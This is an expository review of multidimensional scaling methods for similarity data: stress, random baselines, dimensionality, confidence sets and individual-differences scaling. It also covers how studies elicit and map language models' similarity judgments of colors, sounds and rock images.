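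An accurate map can also have high stress. Borg scattered points at random on a square, added noise to the distances between them, and checked how well scaling recovered the original positions. With 20 points and noise that varied about as much as the distances, stress averaged 0.18 when the program fitted a straight-line relation, which is close to "poor" on Kruskal's scale. But after Procrustes alignment, the coordinates of the recovered maps correlated 0.92 on average with the true ones. Adding points beyond about ten raised the stress but still improved the map, because the errors in each point's many distances partly cancel. Borg's points lay on a plane, though, and his errors were random. With real judgments, high stress may instead mean that the plane is the wrong model.

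### Comparison with random data

Researchers noticed the problem with fixed labels within a few years. Klahr (1969) scaled many sets of random data in *A Monte Carlo Investigation of the Statistical Significance of Kruskal's Nonmetric Scaling* and found that random data for six or seven items are very likely to fit well in two or more dimensions. Stenson and Knoll published similar simulations that year, as did Spence and Ogilvie in 1973. According to Dexter and colleagues, Sturrock and Rocha published the most exhaustive tables in 2000, based on more than 500,000 random matrices, with up to 100 items in one, two and three dimensions.

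The usual test is whether stress is at least two standard deviations below the average for random data. With 20 items, the standard deviation is only 0.009, so even a slightly consistent judge will pass. Spence compares passing to finding that a correlation is not exactly zero, and suggests a stricter standard: an investigator can be much more confident in a map if its stress is only a third to a half of the random average.

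Ekman's colors meet this standard easily. Their stress of 0.023 is less than a tenth of the 0.26 that 15 random items produce. The map of the 36 Morse code signals had a stress of 0.18, about half the random value of roughly 0.35. That map would look nearly worthless by Kruskal's labels, although its layout is easy to interpret.

A permutation test makes its random data by shuffling the judge's own ratings among the pairs. It scales hundreds of these shuffled matrices and compares their stress with that of the original map. Mair and colleagues applied the test to a map of nine measures of managers' performance, which had a stress of 0.241. About 29% of the shuffled matrices had stress at least that low, so the map's fit could easily be due to chance. They also tested a map of 17 symptoms reported by earthquake survivors, this time shuffling the survivors' answers before computing dissimilarities.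 Its stress was 0.184, and fewer than one in a thousand shuffled datasets had stress that low. The test can also distinguish maps that stress alone would not, as Dexter and colleagues showed with two simulated ecological communities whose stress was roughly equal and above 0.2. In one, many species kept to particular habitats, and its stress was far below that of its shuffled versions. The other consisted of species that live almost anywhere, and shuffling made no difference to its stress.

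Judging the map by eye instead is unreliable. Felix and colleagues print a map made from a random matrix, and like any other map it has labeled points, some of them close together. Suppose a random map contains three animals and three tools. There are ten ways to divide six items into two groups of three, and a straight line across the map can produce between three and six of them, depending on where the points lie. So there is at least a 30% chance that a line will separate the animals from the tools. With five of each, the chance falls to between 4% and 10%. But a reader who did not choose the categories in advance can also look for divisions by size, familiarity or country of origin, and will often find one.

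Procrustes alignment can also make unrelated maps look alike. When Borg aligned pairs of random maps, the coordinates correlated 0.57 on average with six points, 0.44 with ten and 0.14 with 100. Another common measure, the congruence coefficient, compares the distances on the two maps. Because distances are never negative, it averages 0.82 for random maps even with 100 points. So a language model's map could have a congruence of 0.82 with a human map even if the two were unrelated.

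### Choosing the number of dimensions

*Examining Similarity Structure*, a review for brain-imaging researchers, states that no statistical test can select the correct number of dimensions. A map with too many dimensions reflects noise, while one with too few distorts the real structure and limits how many items can have the same nearest neighbor.

The most common method is to plot stress against the number of dimensions and look for an "elbow", the point after which more dimensions reduce stress only slightly. In the study of Korean counselors, stress was 0.31, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.13 in two, three, four and five dimensions. One reader might see an elbow at three and another at four. The researchers chose two because a three-dimensional map is hard to show on paper. Isaac and Poor tested the method on artificial data with 6 to 30 points and one to three true dimensions, and found it inadequate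 once the data contained errors. Each extra dimension can fit some of the error, so stress keeps falling gradually and the curve has no sharp bend. The Morse code data have no clear elbow either.

Stenson and Knoll proposed comparing the stress of the chosen solution with that of random data. This can show that a map is worthless, but not how many dimensions it should have, because data with any structure have lower stress than random data in every number of dimensions, including too many. Isaac and Poor suggested choosing the number of dimensions at which the difference in stress is largest. This rule often gave the right answer in their own simulations, but Spence reports that it was frequently wrong on his data.

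Spence and Graef's 1974 program M-SPACE compares the whole stress curve with curves from simulated data whose number of dimensions and noise level are known. For the Morse code signals, the best match was simulated data with two dimensions and moderate noise. M-SPACE handles only 12 to 36 items and at most four dimensions, and its answer depends on the real errors being like the simulated ones.

Many researchers rely on interpretability instead, keeping a dimension if the items vary along it in a way they can name. *MM-MDS*, a database of similarity ratings for pictures of objects, also recommends using prior hypotheses about the number of dimensions when there is no clear elbow. Both approaches guard against adding meaningless dimensions just to reduce stress. The danger of relying on interpretability, as with the animals and tools, is that people find patterns in noise, and every added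 dimension gives them another chance to do so. Using too few dimensions can also hide real structure. In one study of rock images, hue emerged clearly only with ten dimensions.

A less subjective approach is to hold out some of the pairs, fit maps with one, two, three or more dimensions to the rest, and check how well the distances on each map predict the order of the held-out pairs. Stress on the fitted pairs keeps falling as dimensions are added, but predictions get worse once the map starts to fit noise.

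Testing a map on hidden judgments takes a lot of items. Simulations by Spence and Domoney suggest that the visible fraction of the pairs should be more than six times the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. With 20 items, that is more than 60% of the pairs for two dimensions and 90% for three. With ten items and two dimensions, it is more than 120%, so no pairs can be hidden. Also, if the hidden judgments contain the same bias as the visible ones, a map that reproduces the bias will predict them better.

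*ThreatSim*, a database of image pairs rated for similarity, mentions a Bayesian method by the psychologist Michael Lee as a more objective way to trade stress against simplicity. Lee's criterion, published in 2001, adds a penalty for every coordinate to the misfit of the map. For $n$ items in $k$ dimensions, the investigator chooses the $k$ with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i<j}\left(\delta_{ij}-d_{ij}\right)^2 + nk\,\ln\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

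where $\delta_{ij}$ are the dissimilarities, $d_{ij}$ the distances on the map, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in the dissimilarities. With ten items, each dimension adds ten coordinates and each coordinate costs $\ln 45$, or about 3.8. A third dimension is therefore worth having only if it reduces the first term by more than 38.

The formula's main weakness is that the investigator has to supply $\sigma$, the noise in the ratings. Halving $\sigma$ makes the first term four times as large but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the same matrix can yield two dimensions with one estimate of $\sigma$ and five with another. With human judges, researchers can estimate $\sigma$ from how much people disagree. The formula also treats the ratings as distances with noise added, an assumption that nonmetric scaling was designed to avoid.

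### Confidence sets for the points

Even when the number of dimensions is right, the data leave each item's position somewhat uncertain, and a map drawn with dots doesn't show this. One older check, the jackknife, leaves out one item at a time and measures how far the others move. This tests the map's stability but doesn't give the probability that a point is in the right place.

Vishwanath and Arias-Castro (2025), in *Confidence Sets for Multidimensional Scaling*, give a method for drawing a confidence region around every point on the map. They assume that each entry in the matrix is a true squared distance plus an independent random error that averages zero. In a 90% confidence set, there is a 90% chance that the true configuration, suitably rotated, reflected and shifted, has all its points inside their regions at once. This is much stronger than a 90% chance for each point separately,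 which would leave an average of three points outside their regions on a map of 30 items.

To find out how large the regions must be, the program computes the residuals, the differences between the data and the squared distances on the map. It multiplies each residual by a random number, adds the results to the map's squared distances, and scales the altered matrix. It repeats this many times to estimate how far the points tend to stray. This procedure, the multiplier bootstrap, also works when larger distances have larger errors. Vishwanath and Arias-Castro illustrated it with noisy distances between 30 American cities, drawing an ellipse around each city's estimated location. They also derived a formula for the regions that needs no repeated scaling, but it is often less accurate with a limited number of items.

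For a color circle, such regions would show whether the data determine the order of two neighboring hues or only their general area. The theory covers classical scaling, but most similarity studies use nonmetric scaling. It also assumes the number of dimensions is known, so it can't help choose that number.

### Repeated answers from a language model

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times, far more often than a human judge would. Averaging 100 independent answers cuts the random variation in a rating to a tenth. But if the prompt pushes certain ratings up or down, averaging doesn't remove the effect, because it is present in every answer.

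Some of these effects are harmless. If a model uses only the upper half of the scale but keeps the pairs in the same order, nonmetric scaling gives the same map. Others add a dimension to the map. Suppose a prompt leads a model to rate two colors as less alike whenever one has a simple name, such as "red", and the other a compound name, such as "sky blue". If this adds a constant $b$ to the squared dissimilarity of every mixed pair, then by Pythagoras's theorem it has exactly the same effect as adding an axis with the simple names at 0 and the compound names at $\sqrt{b}$. The color circle would become two half-circles, or two broken rings, at different heights.

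If the effect is strong, the usual checks would all favor keeping this axis. Stress would drop when the program adds the dimension, the map would fit much better than maps made from shuffled data, and the distances would predict held-out ratings from the same prompt. A researcher might interpret the axis as a difference between basic and unusual colors. More repetitions would shrink the confidence regions, but around the wrong positions, because the errors no longer average zero.

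Lee's criterion is especially prone to adding too many dimensions if the researcher estimates $\sigma$ from repeated answers to one prompt. Each repetition lowers the estimated noise in the averages, so smaller and smaller irregularities justify another dimension. If the model is set to give its most probable answer every time, as some researchers do, the repeated answers may be identical. Then $\sigma$ is zero, and only a perfect fit would satisfy the criterion.

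Researchers can estimate the noise better by varying the wording of the prompt and the order of the questions, then measuring how much the ratings differ between versions. They can also fit the map to ratings from some wordings and use it to predict ratings from others. A dimension that only one wording created should make those predictions worse. But varying the prompt won't expose an effect that comes from the color names themselves, because it will appear with every wording. To detect it, researchers would have to change the names, for example by replacing "sky blue" with "azure", and see whether the point moves along the extra axis.

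## How are similarity judgments collected from a language model?

The most direct way is to ask for a number. A prompt for colors might read:

> Rate how alike these two colors are, from 1 (nothing in common) to 7 (the same color). Reply with the number only.
>
> First color: orange
>
> Second color: red
>
> Rating:

A program sends this prompt once for every pair. Each prompt usually starts a new conversation, because the model's later ratings may shift to match earlier ones in the same conversation.

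### Ratings of pairs

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, collected ratings like this from OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of their sets was Ekman's 14 colors, which they wrote as hex codes, the six-character codes computers use for colors. They asked about each pair ten times, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the answers. Every prompt also included the same three worked examples with human ratings, which were needed to get numerical replies.

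The examples included only three of the human ratings, but a prompt that begins with people's ratings of some pairs can lead the model to continue a table of human data. The resulting map may show how the model predicts people will answer, which could differ from how it would group the colors if the prompt didn't mention people.

Ogg and Wolmetz (2024), in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, tried to simulate a group of subjects. They gave each run of a model a title and surname, such as "Dr. Kim", and had it rate the similarity of pairs from a set of 67 items on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4's simulated participants agreed with one another more than real people do, so ratings collected under 20 invented names are not as independent as ratings from 20 people.

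If the researcher can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, one question can replace many repetitions. Let $p(r)$ be the probability of rating $r$. The average over all possible ratings is

$$\bar r = \sum_r r\,p(r)$$

If a model gives a pair of items a rating of 3 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5, and 5 with probability 0.3, its most probable rating is 4 and its probability-weighted average is 4.1. Another pair might have the same most probable rating but an average of 3.8, so using the average breaks many of the ties that a seven-point scale produces. Averaging ten sampled answers would estimate the 4.1 with a typical error of about 0.2.

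*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probabilities in the same way to measure which order of a word pair a model prefers. For similarity ratings, the scale should consist of single digits, because a rating such as 0.76 usually takes several tokens. Many companies don't release the probabilities. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning, so the researcher still has to sample several chains of reasoning.

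### Triplets

Triplet tasks need no rating scale because they only require a choice. The model gets three items and picks the odd one out, or picks which of two items is more like a reference item. If it picks "car" as the odd one out from "dog, cat, car", it has judged dog and cat to be more alike than dog and car, and more alike than cat and car. This gives two comparisons between pairs, whereas a choice with a reference item gives one.

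With a large set of objects, it is impossible to ask a model about every combination. THINGS, a database of everyday objects that psychologists often use, has 1,854 objects, which form about 1.7 million pairs and 1.06 billion triplets. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices each from GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision, covering 0.44% of the triplets. Each pair of objects appeared in about eight of the sampled triplets on average. GPT-3.5 couldn't take images, so it received each object's name and a short description, while Gemini Pro Vision received photographs.

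Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used triplets with a reference item to compare 77 models on 128 objects. They estimated how many triplets they needed with the formula $n\,d\,\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ the number of dimensions. For 128 objects and 30 dimensions, this gives about 26,900. They collected 35,000 per model and set aside a fifth to check the result. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for 1,854 objects, for which the formula gives roughly 1.3 million triplets, and their sample was comfortably larger than that.

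Another way to ask fewer questions is to request a description of each item, since the number of descriptions grows only in proportion to the number of items. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, had people describe images and used a language model to compute how similar the descriptions were. This predicted human similarity ratings poorly until they reweighted the model's features to fit known ratings. Another drawback, when the method is used to map a model, is that the similarities come partly from the program that compares the descriptions.

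### Choosing from a list and free association

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used two other tasks to map 5,000 nouns in eight models. In the forced-choice task, the model is given a cue word and 16 candidates, and picks the two most similar or closely related to the cue. The candidate lists are shuffled so that each cue appears with every other word exactly once, which takes 313 questions per cue. In the free-association task, the model is given only the cue and produces five words of its own. Each model did this 126 times per cue.

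Both tasks produce a table of counts with a row for each cue and a column for each response. Schiekiera and colleagues first reweighted the counts so that words the model gives for almost every cue matter less. They then computed the similarity of two cues from the angle between their rows, which makes it a derived similarity in Davison's terms. Two words therefore count as similar if they lead to the same responses, even if the model never picks one for the other.

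With free association, most of the table is empty. The models produced about 18,600 different words on average, but only about 22 different words for any one cue. Two unrelated cues often share no responses at all, so their similarity is exactly zero, and a scaling program can't tell which of the unrelated pairs are further apart. Forced choice confines the responses to the same 5,000 words and makes the model choose even when nothing on the list is closely related, so the rows overlap more. (It was also the better guide to the models' hidden states.)

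Neither task measures similarity alone. For instance, the worked example in the forced-choice prompt gives "cat" and "leash" as the answers for "dog", though a leash is only associated with dogs, not similar to them.

| Study | Task | Items | Questions per model | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marjieh and colleagues (colors) | Rate pairs, 0–1 | 14 | 10 for each of 91 pairs | 0.7 |
| Ogg and Wolmetz | Rate pairs, 0–100 | 67 | 2,211 pairs per simulated participant | 1.0 |
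| Du and colleagues | Odd one out | 1,854 | 4.7 million | 0.01 |
| Studdiford and colleagues | Closer to a reference | 128 | 35,000 | Each model's default |
| Schiekiera and colleagues | Two out of 16 | 5,000 | 1.565 million | Most probable answer |
| Schiekiera and colleagues | Free association | 5,000 | 630,000 | 0.7 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. The model almost always gives its most probable answer when the temperature is near zero, and samples answers according to their probabilities when it is 1.

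### Fitting an embedding to sampled triplets

A study that samples less than 1% of the triplets has to estimate the similarity matrix from a model of how the choices are made. Du and colleagues used sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), a method psychologists had developed for human triplet data. An embedding, like a configuration, gives every item a list of coordinates. In SPoSE no coordinate can be negative, and each one represents how much of some property the item has.

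The method measures the similarity of two objects by their inner product: multiply their weights on each dimension and add up the results. For objects $i$, $j$ and $k$, the probability that the judge keeps $i$ and $j$ together and rejects $k$ is

$$P(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "metal", and the weights are (2, 0) for a dog, (1.5, 0) for a cat and (0, 2) for a car. The inner product is 3 for dog and cat, and zero for the other two pairs. The car is then the odd one out with probability $e^3/(e^3+2)$, or about 91%.

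The program starts with random weights and adjusts them to minimize

$$-\sum_{\text{triplets}} \ln P(\text{observed choice}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_i\sum_s x_{is}$$

The first term falls as the observed choices become more probable. The second penalizes weight, so an object keeps weight on a dimension only if that helps predict choices. Cross-validation sets $\lambda$, the size of the penalty. Du and colleagues started with 100 dimensions and removed those on which no object had a weight of at least 0.1. They also removed dimensions that largely duplicated others, then kept 66 to match the number in an existing embedding of human choices, so the number 66 is not a finding about the models.

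An MDS map can be rotated freely, but rotating a SPoSE embedding would generally make some weights negative or increase the total penalty. SPoSE's axes can therefore be interpreted directly, although different random starts give somewhat different dimensions. Another difference is that the size of SPoSE's weights reflects how consistent the choices are. Halving every weight in the example wouldn't change the shape of the arrangement, but it would lower the probability of rejecting the car from 91% to 51%.

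Inner products also can't be read as distances. The cat's inner product with the dog is 3 but with itself is only 2.25, which would put the cat closer to the dog than to itself. To get an ordinary similarity matrix that MDS can turn into a map, a researcher can compute how often the embedding predicts that two objects will be grouped together, averaged over all possible third objects.

Studdiford and colleagues instead used ordinal embedding, a method closely related to nonmetric scaling. It places points so that the distances between them reproduce the choices. Their human data came from odd-one-out choices analyzed with SPoSE, so both the task and the method differed between people and models. In a separate check, however, the two approaches gave comparable structures.

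### Design choices that can change the map

Wording can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) warns that small rephrasings can shift a model's numerical answer or reverse its choice between two things. It is also easy to change the meaning by accident, since asking whether things are "similar", "related" or "similar in appearance" poses different questions. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measured the effect of wording on models' judgments of stories. The median correlation between two sets of judgments was 0.82 when the same model was asked about a different pair of evaluative terms, and 0.72 when different models were asked about the same terms. If similarity ratings behave like this, researchers can conclude little from a difference between two models' maps until they know how much each map changes with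 the wording.

The order of the items can also affect the judgments. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) presented pairs of sentences containing the word "just" in both orders. The average difference between the orders was statistically significant for every model but never larger than 0.039. Larger differences in individual pairs can cancel out in an average, so individual pairs are worth checking. Researchers usually randomize the order to address this. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a protocol for pairwise choices that shuffles the items, gives them random labels and uses four versions of the instructions. For similarity ratings, researchers often average the two orders, which also removes any real asymmetry in the judgments.

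Setting the temperature close to zero makes a study easier to repeat, but hides how close the model came to giving a different answer. It also doesn't guarantee identical replies. Du and colleagues repeated 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each at a temperature of 0.01, where GPT-3.5 should nearly always give the same answer. Yet they estimated from the disagreements that no method could predict more than about 65% of its individual choices.

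Some replies are unusable. In the forced-choice task, 85% of first replies followed the rules, with individual models ranging from 62% to 97%. Schiekiera and colleagues sent a corrective prompt and then up to five retries at a higher temperature, which raised the share to 96%, but the retried answers were given under different conditions from the first replies. Refusals are a bigger problem because they are rarely random. Gemini Pro Vision refused to judge some triplets because it treated the images as sensitive, and Du and colleagues replaced those images. Dropping such trials would leave the least data about the items that the model handles differently.

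Researchers must also decide whether the model should reason before it answers. Du and colleagues asked for the answer first and the explanation second, so the explanation couldn't influence the choice. Models that reason by default reverse this order, and the *Multiple latent orderings* protocol reads their answers only after the reasoning. A model that first writes "both are warm colors" may then rate all warm pairs alike, producing tight clusters instead of the smooth circle that quick answers would have given. While reasoning, the model might also recognize the task and recall published results. Running the study both ways would show whether reasoning has these effects.

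### What a ranking does and doesn't correct

Nonmetric scaling depends only on the order of the pairs, so how a model uses the rating scale doesn't matter as long as that order stays the same. But rounding turns distinct similarities into ties, and a preference for particular numbers can reverse the order of pairs whose true similarities are close.

Differences in scale use also matter when ratings come from different conditions. If one wording produces ratings a point higher than another, and each wording covers half the pairs, the ranking will be correct within each half but wrong overall. Every wording should therefore cover every pair, or the program should compare only ratings collected with the same wording.

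Averaging ratings across prompt wordings gives more influence to wordings that produce a wider spread of ratings. Suppose one wording produces ratings of 6 for red-orange and 2 for blue-green, while another produces 4 and 5. Red-orange has the higher average, 5 against 3.5. If the second wording had produced 1 and 7 instead, it would still rank blue-green higher, but the averages would be 3.5 and 4.5, reversing the overall order. Converting each wording's ratings to ranks before averaging prevents this.

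### Why averages can mislead

Averaging over prompts or models can also create structure that no individual prompt or model has. Ashby, Maddox and Lee (1994), in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, showed that MDS tends to fit averaged similarity ratings well, often very well, even when it fails for every individual. They suspected that averaging makes the data more symmetric than any individual's ratings.

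Three items are enough to see how this can happen. Each row below gives one judge's dissimilarities.

| | AB | BC | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

No judge's numbers can be distances, because each row violates the triangle inequality. The averages form a perfect equilateral triangle.

Averaging judgments across prompts can also add a dimension. Suppose a model compares a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square only by color under one prompt and only by shape under another. The judgments from each prompt place the four items at two points on a line. In the average, items that differ in one respect are half as dissimilar as items that differ in both, and nonmetric scaling places them at the corners of a square with zero stress. The model then appears to weigh both color and shape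 when it compares items, although each answer depended on only one of them.

*Avoiding the dangers of averaging across subjects when using multidimensional scaling* proposes a Bayesian measure that, like Lee's criterion, accounts for both fit and the number of dimensions. This may keep researchers from reading too much into a good fit, but no measure computed only from the average can recover the two prompts from the square. *Examining Similarity Structure* points out that an average of matrices with little in common represents none of them.

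### Individual-differences scaling

The alternative is to keep the matrices separate and fit them together. Individual-differences scaling (INDSCAL), which Carroll and Chang published in 1970, assumes that all judges share one configuration but give its dimensions different weights. The Psychometric Society credits Horan with proposing the underlying model in 1969. The distance between items $i$ and $j$ for judge $k$ is

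$$d_{ijk} = \sqrt{\sum_s w_{ks}\,(x_{is}-x_{js})^2}$$

where $x_{is}$ is the position of item $i$ on dimension $s$, the same for everyone, and $w_{ks}$ is the weight that judge $k$ gives that dimension. *individual difference scaling*, a software help page, calls these weights saliences. For a language model, each prompt wording can count as a judge, and so can each model.

In the example with colored shapes, the shared configuration is the square, with color on one axis and shape on the other. The first prompt has weights of 1 for color and 0 for shape, and the second has the reverse. The weights show that the judgments under each prompt depended on only one feature, which averaging them had hidden.

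Carroll and Chang's program double-centers each judge's squared dissimilarities, as in classical scaling. If the scaling model is right, the entries of the new tables are $\sum_s w_{ks}x_{is}x_{js}$, and the program searches for the positions and weights that best fit all the tables at once. *Nonmetric individual differences multidimensional scaling* (Takane, Young and de Leeuw, 1977) presents a later version that can work from rank order alone and allows missing ratings. It can also treat ratings as comparable only within one judge, which solves the problem of the language model using the scale differently under different wordings.

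INDSCAL also fixes the axes, which ordinary MDS leaves free to rotate. *Mapping medical careers*, which used the method on medical students' career preferences, illustrates this with travel times between towns. Winter weather lengthens journeys in the north but hardly affects the east–west direction, so comparing winter with summer shows which way north is. This works only if the judges weight the dimensions differently. Ogg and Wolmetz's GPT-4 participants mostly agreed with one another, so they would be much less useful here than several prompt wordings or several models.

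The weights can also help identify artifacts. If only one wording produces the extra axis separating simple from compound color names, that axis should have a large weight for that wording and weights near zero for the others. A study of Ekman's 14 colors with ten wordings and five models would need 4,550 ratings, about as many as repeating a single wording ten times with each model.

However, the prompts may not share a configuration. INDSCAL can stretch or shrink the color circle along its axes for each prompt, but it can't move an individual color to the other side. If a prompt makes the model group colors by the objects associated with them, no set of weights on hue and brightness will describe the result. The researcher should therefore check the fit for each prompt and make a separate map for any prompt that fits badly.

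## Do the maps recover the known structure of color, sound, smell and visual texture?

Perception is the best place to test psychological scaling on language models because psychologists have already mapped how people judge colors, musical notes and many other stimuli. If a model's ratings produce a very different map from the human one, either the model organizes the domain differently or the method has failed. Agreement between the maps wouldn't show how the model arrived at its ratings.

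### Six domains described in text

Marjieh and colleagues collected similarity ratings from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in six domains, including Ekman's colors. Each prompt described two stimuli in numbers, symbols or words, without images or sound. The researchers correlated the average ratings with human data for the same pairs, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). The table gives the highest correlation in each domain.

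| Domain | Stimuli | Description in the prompt | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 notes over two octaves | Frequency in hertz | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones | Decibels | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Color | 14 colors | Hex codes | 0.84 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | Phonetic symbols | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavors | Names, such as "quinine" | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | Names, such as "cello" | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

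The result for consonants is better than it looks, because people also agree less about consonants. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated 0.63 for consonants and 0.95 for pitch. GPT-4 therefore predicted the human averages almost as well as another group of people would have. Without such a figure for taste or timbre, the low correlations for those two could come from the models or from noise in the human data.

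The pitch and consonant ratings were also new, so the models could not have memorized them during training, whereas Ekman's ratings have been in print since 1954.

In the three domains with the highest correlations, the prompt described the stimuli in numbers. A model can do arithmetic on numbers, so these results need the closest scrutiny.

### The color wheel and the pitch helix

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a map has the right shape, so Marjieh and colleagues also scaled the ratings. To fill in the color map, they had GPT-4 rate the similarity of 23 colors, Ekman's 14 plus others interpolated between them. Scaling these ratings produced the familiar color wheel.

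People hear notes that are close in frequency as similar, but Western listeners also hear a special similarity between notes an octave apart, where one frequency is twice the other. In the models' ratings, similarity also fell as the interval between two notes grew, then jumped at 12 semitones, which is one octave. A straight line can't reproduce this jump, but a helix with one octave per turn can, because each note lies directly above the note an octave lower. Scaling GPT-3's ratings in three dimensions produced this helix.

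Before scaling, the researchers smoothed the ratings by replacing each pair's similarity with the average for all pairs separated by the same interval. This favors a regular curve, such as a line, circle or helix, and makes the map look tidier than one made from the raw ratings. But smoothing can't create the jump in similarity at 12 semitones that makes each turn of the helix one octave long.

### What hex codes give away

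A hex code specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should mix. Pure blue is 0000FF, yellow is FFFF00 (full red and full green), and red is FF0000. If each of the three amounts runs from 0 to 1, ordinary geometry gives these distances from blue:

| | Cyan | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from blue | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.41 |

The distances increase until yellow and then fall, just as Ekman's ratings of violet did. So a model could produce a rough color circle by subtracting the numbers in the codes, without any information about how colors look.

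To test for this, Marjieh and colleagues replaced each code with the nearest name from an online list, such as "azure", "guppie green" or "vivid gamboge". GPT-4's correlation with the human ratings fell only from 0.84 to 0.79, even though the two longest wavelengths both became "red". GPT-4 can therefore reach a high correlation without doing arithmetic on codes in the prompt. It could still have recalled the codes from memory, because websites list these unusual names next to their codes. The test also doesn't rule out recall of Ekman's published results.

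In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of all pairs of 93 colors from their hex codes, without examples of human ratings. They compared the results with ratings from 426 people with typical color vision. To compare the models with arithmetic on the color codes, they also computed the distance between each pair of codes, and the color difference given by a standard formula based on LAB, a color space meant to reflect how colors look.

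In addition to correlating the matrices, they tested whether the colors could be matched without labels. A program received the two matrices with the color labels removed and had to work out which color in one corresponded to which in the other. If it pairs color $i$ with $k$ and color $j$ with $l$, then $i$ and $j$ should be about as dissimilar in the first matrix as $k$ and $l$ are in the second. The program therefore minimizes

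$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the two dissimilarity matrices and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how strongly the program pairs color $i$ with color $k$. Guessing would match about 1% of the colors correctly.

| Compared with human ratings | Correlation | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
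| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distance between hex codes | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-3.5's correlation was hardly better than simple subtraction's, and even GPT-4's was only slightly above the formula's, so correlations of this size are weak evidence that a model has learned how colors look. The matching test is much stronger evidence for GPT-4, since neither formula comes close to 91%.

Low matching rates are harder to interpret. If the colors formed a perfectly even circle, a program could shift every color by one place without changing any distance, and every match would be wrong. Real color perception can also produce a low rate. The ratings of 257 people with red-green color blindness matched those of people with typical vision for only 7.5% of the colors.

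### Shifting the notes

The 25 frequencies in the original pitch prompts belonged to standard notes, so a model could have recognized 440 hertz as the note A and relied on facts about named notes. To test this, Marjieh and colleagues shifted the frequencies at random by a tenth of a semitone, so that they no longer matched any standard note. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.92 to 0.95, perhaps because the exact values had made the jump in its ratings at the octave too large.

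This makes it unlikely that the model used a simple lookup table, but it could still have calculated its ratings. A tenth of a semitone changes a frequency by only 0.6%, so two notes an octave apart still have a frequency ratio between about 1.98 and 2.02. A model could easily pass the test by dividing one frequency by the other if it had learned from texts on music that notes with a ratio of 2 sound alike. GPT-4's explanations fit this account, since they correctly mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons with an exact 2:1 ratio. But a model's explanation of a rating may not describe how it produced the rating.

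Judging loudness takes even less knowledge. The eight tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and a model could rank the pairs sensibly by subtracting one number from the other. The correlation of 0.89 is therefore the least informative of the high scores.

### Rocks in eight dimensions

Photographs of rocks come with no such numbers. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 of them, 12 for each of 30 types of rock. They showed models all 64,620 pairs and asked them to rate the visual similarity of each pair from 1 to 9. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and three with public weights: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

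Earlier studies had collected human ratings of the same photographs and scaled them in eight dimensions. Seven of the dimensions had clear interpretations, such as how light, shiny or coarse-grained the rocks are, and the eighth seemed to involve shape. Sanders and colleagues ran nonmetric scaling on each model's ratings, also in eight dimensions. They then fitted the result to the human map using a version of Procrustes alignment that can stretch each dimension separately as well as rotate the map. For comparison, they made maps from the internal features of ResNet-50, an older network that only classifies images.

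| Correlation with the human map | GPT-4o, 8 dimensions | GPT-4o, 10 dimensions | Qwen, 8 dimensions | ResNet-50, 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Roughness | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Organization of the texture | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Strength of color | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
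| Hue (red or green) | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Possibly shape | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

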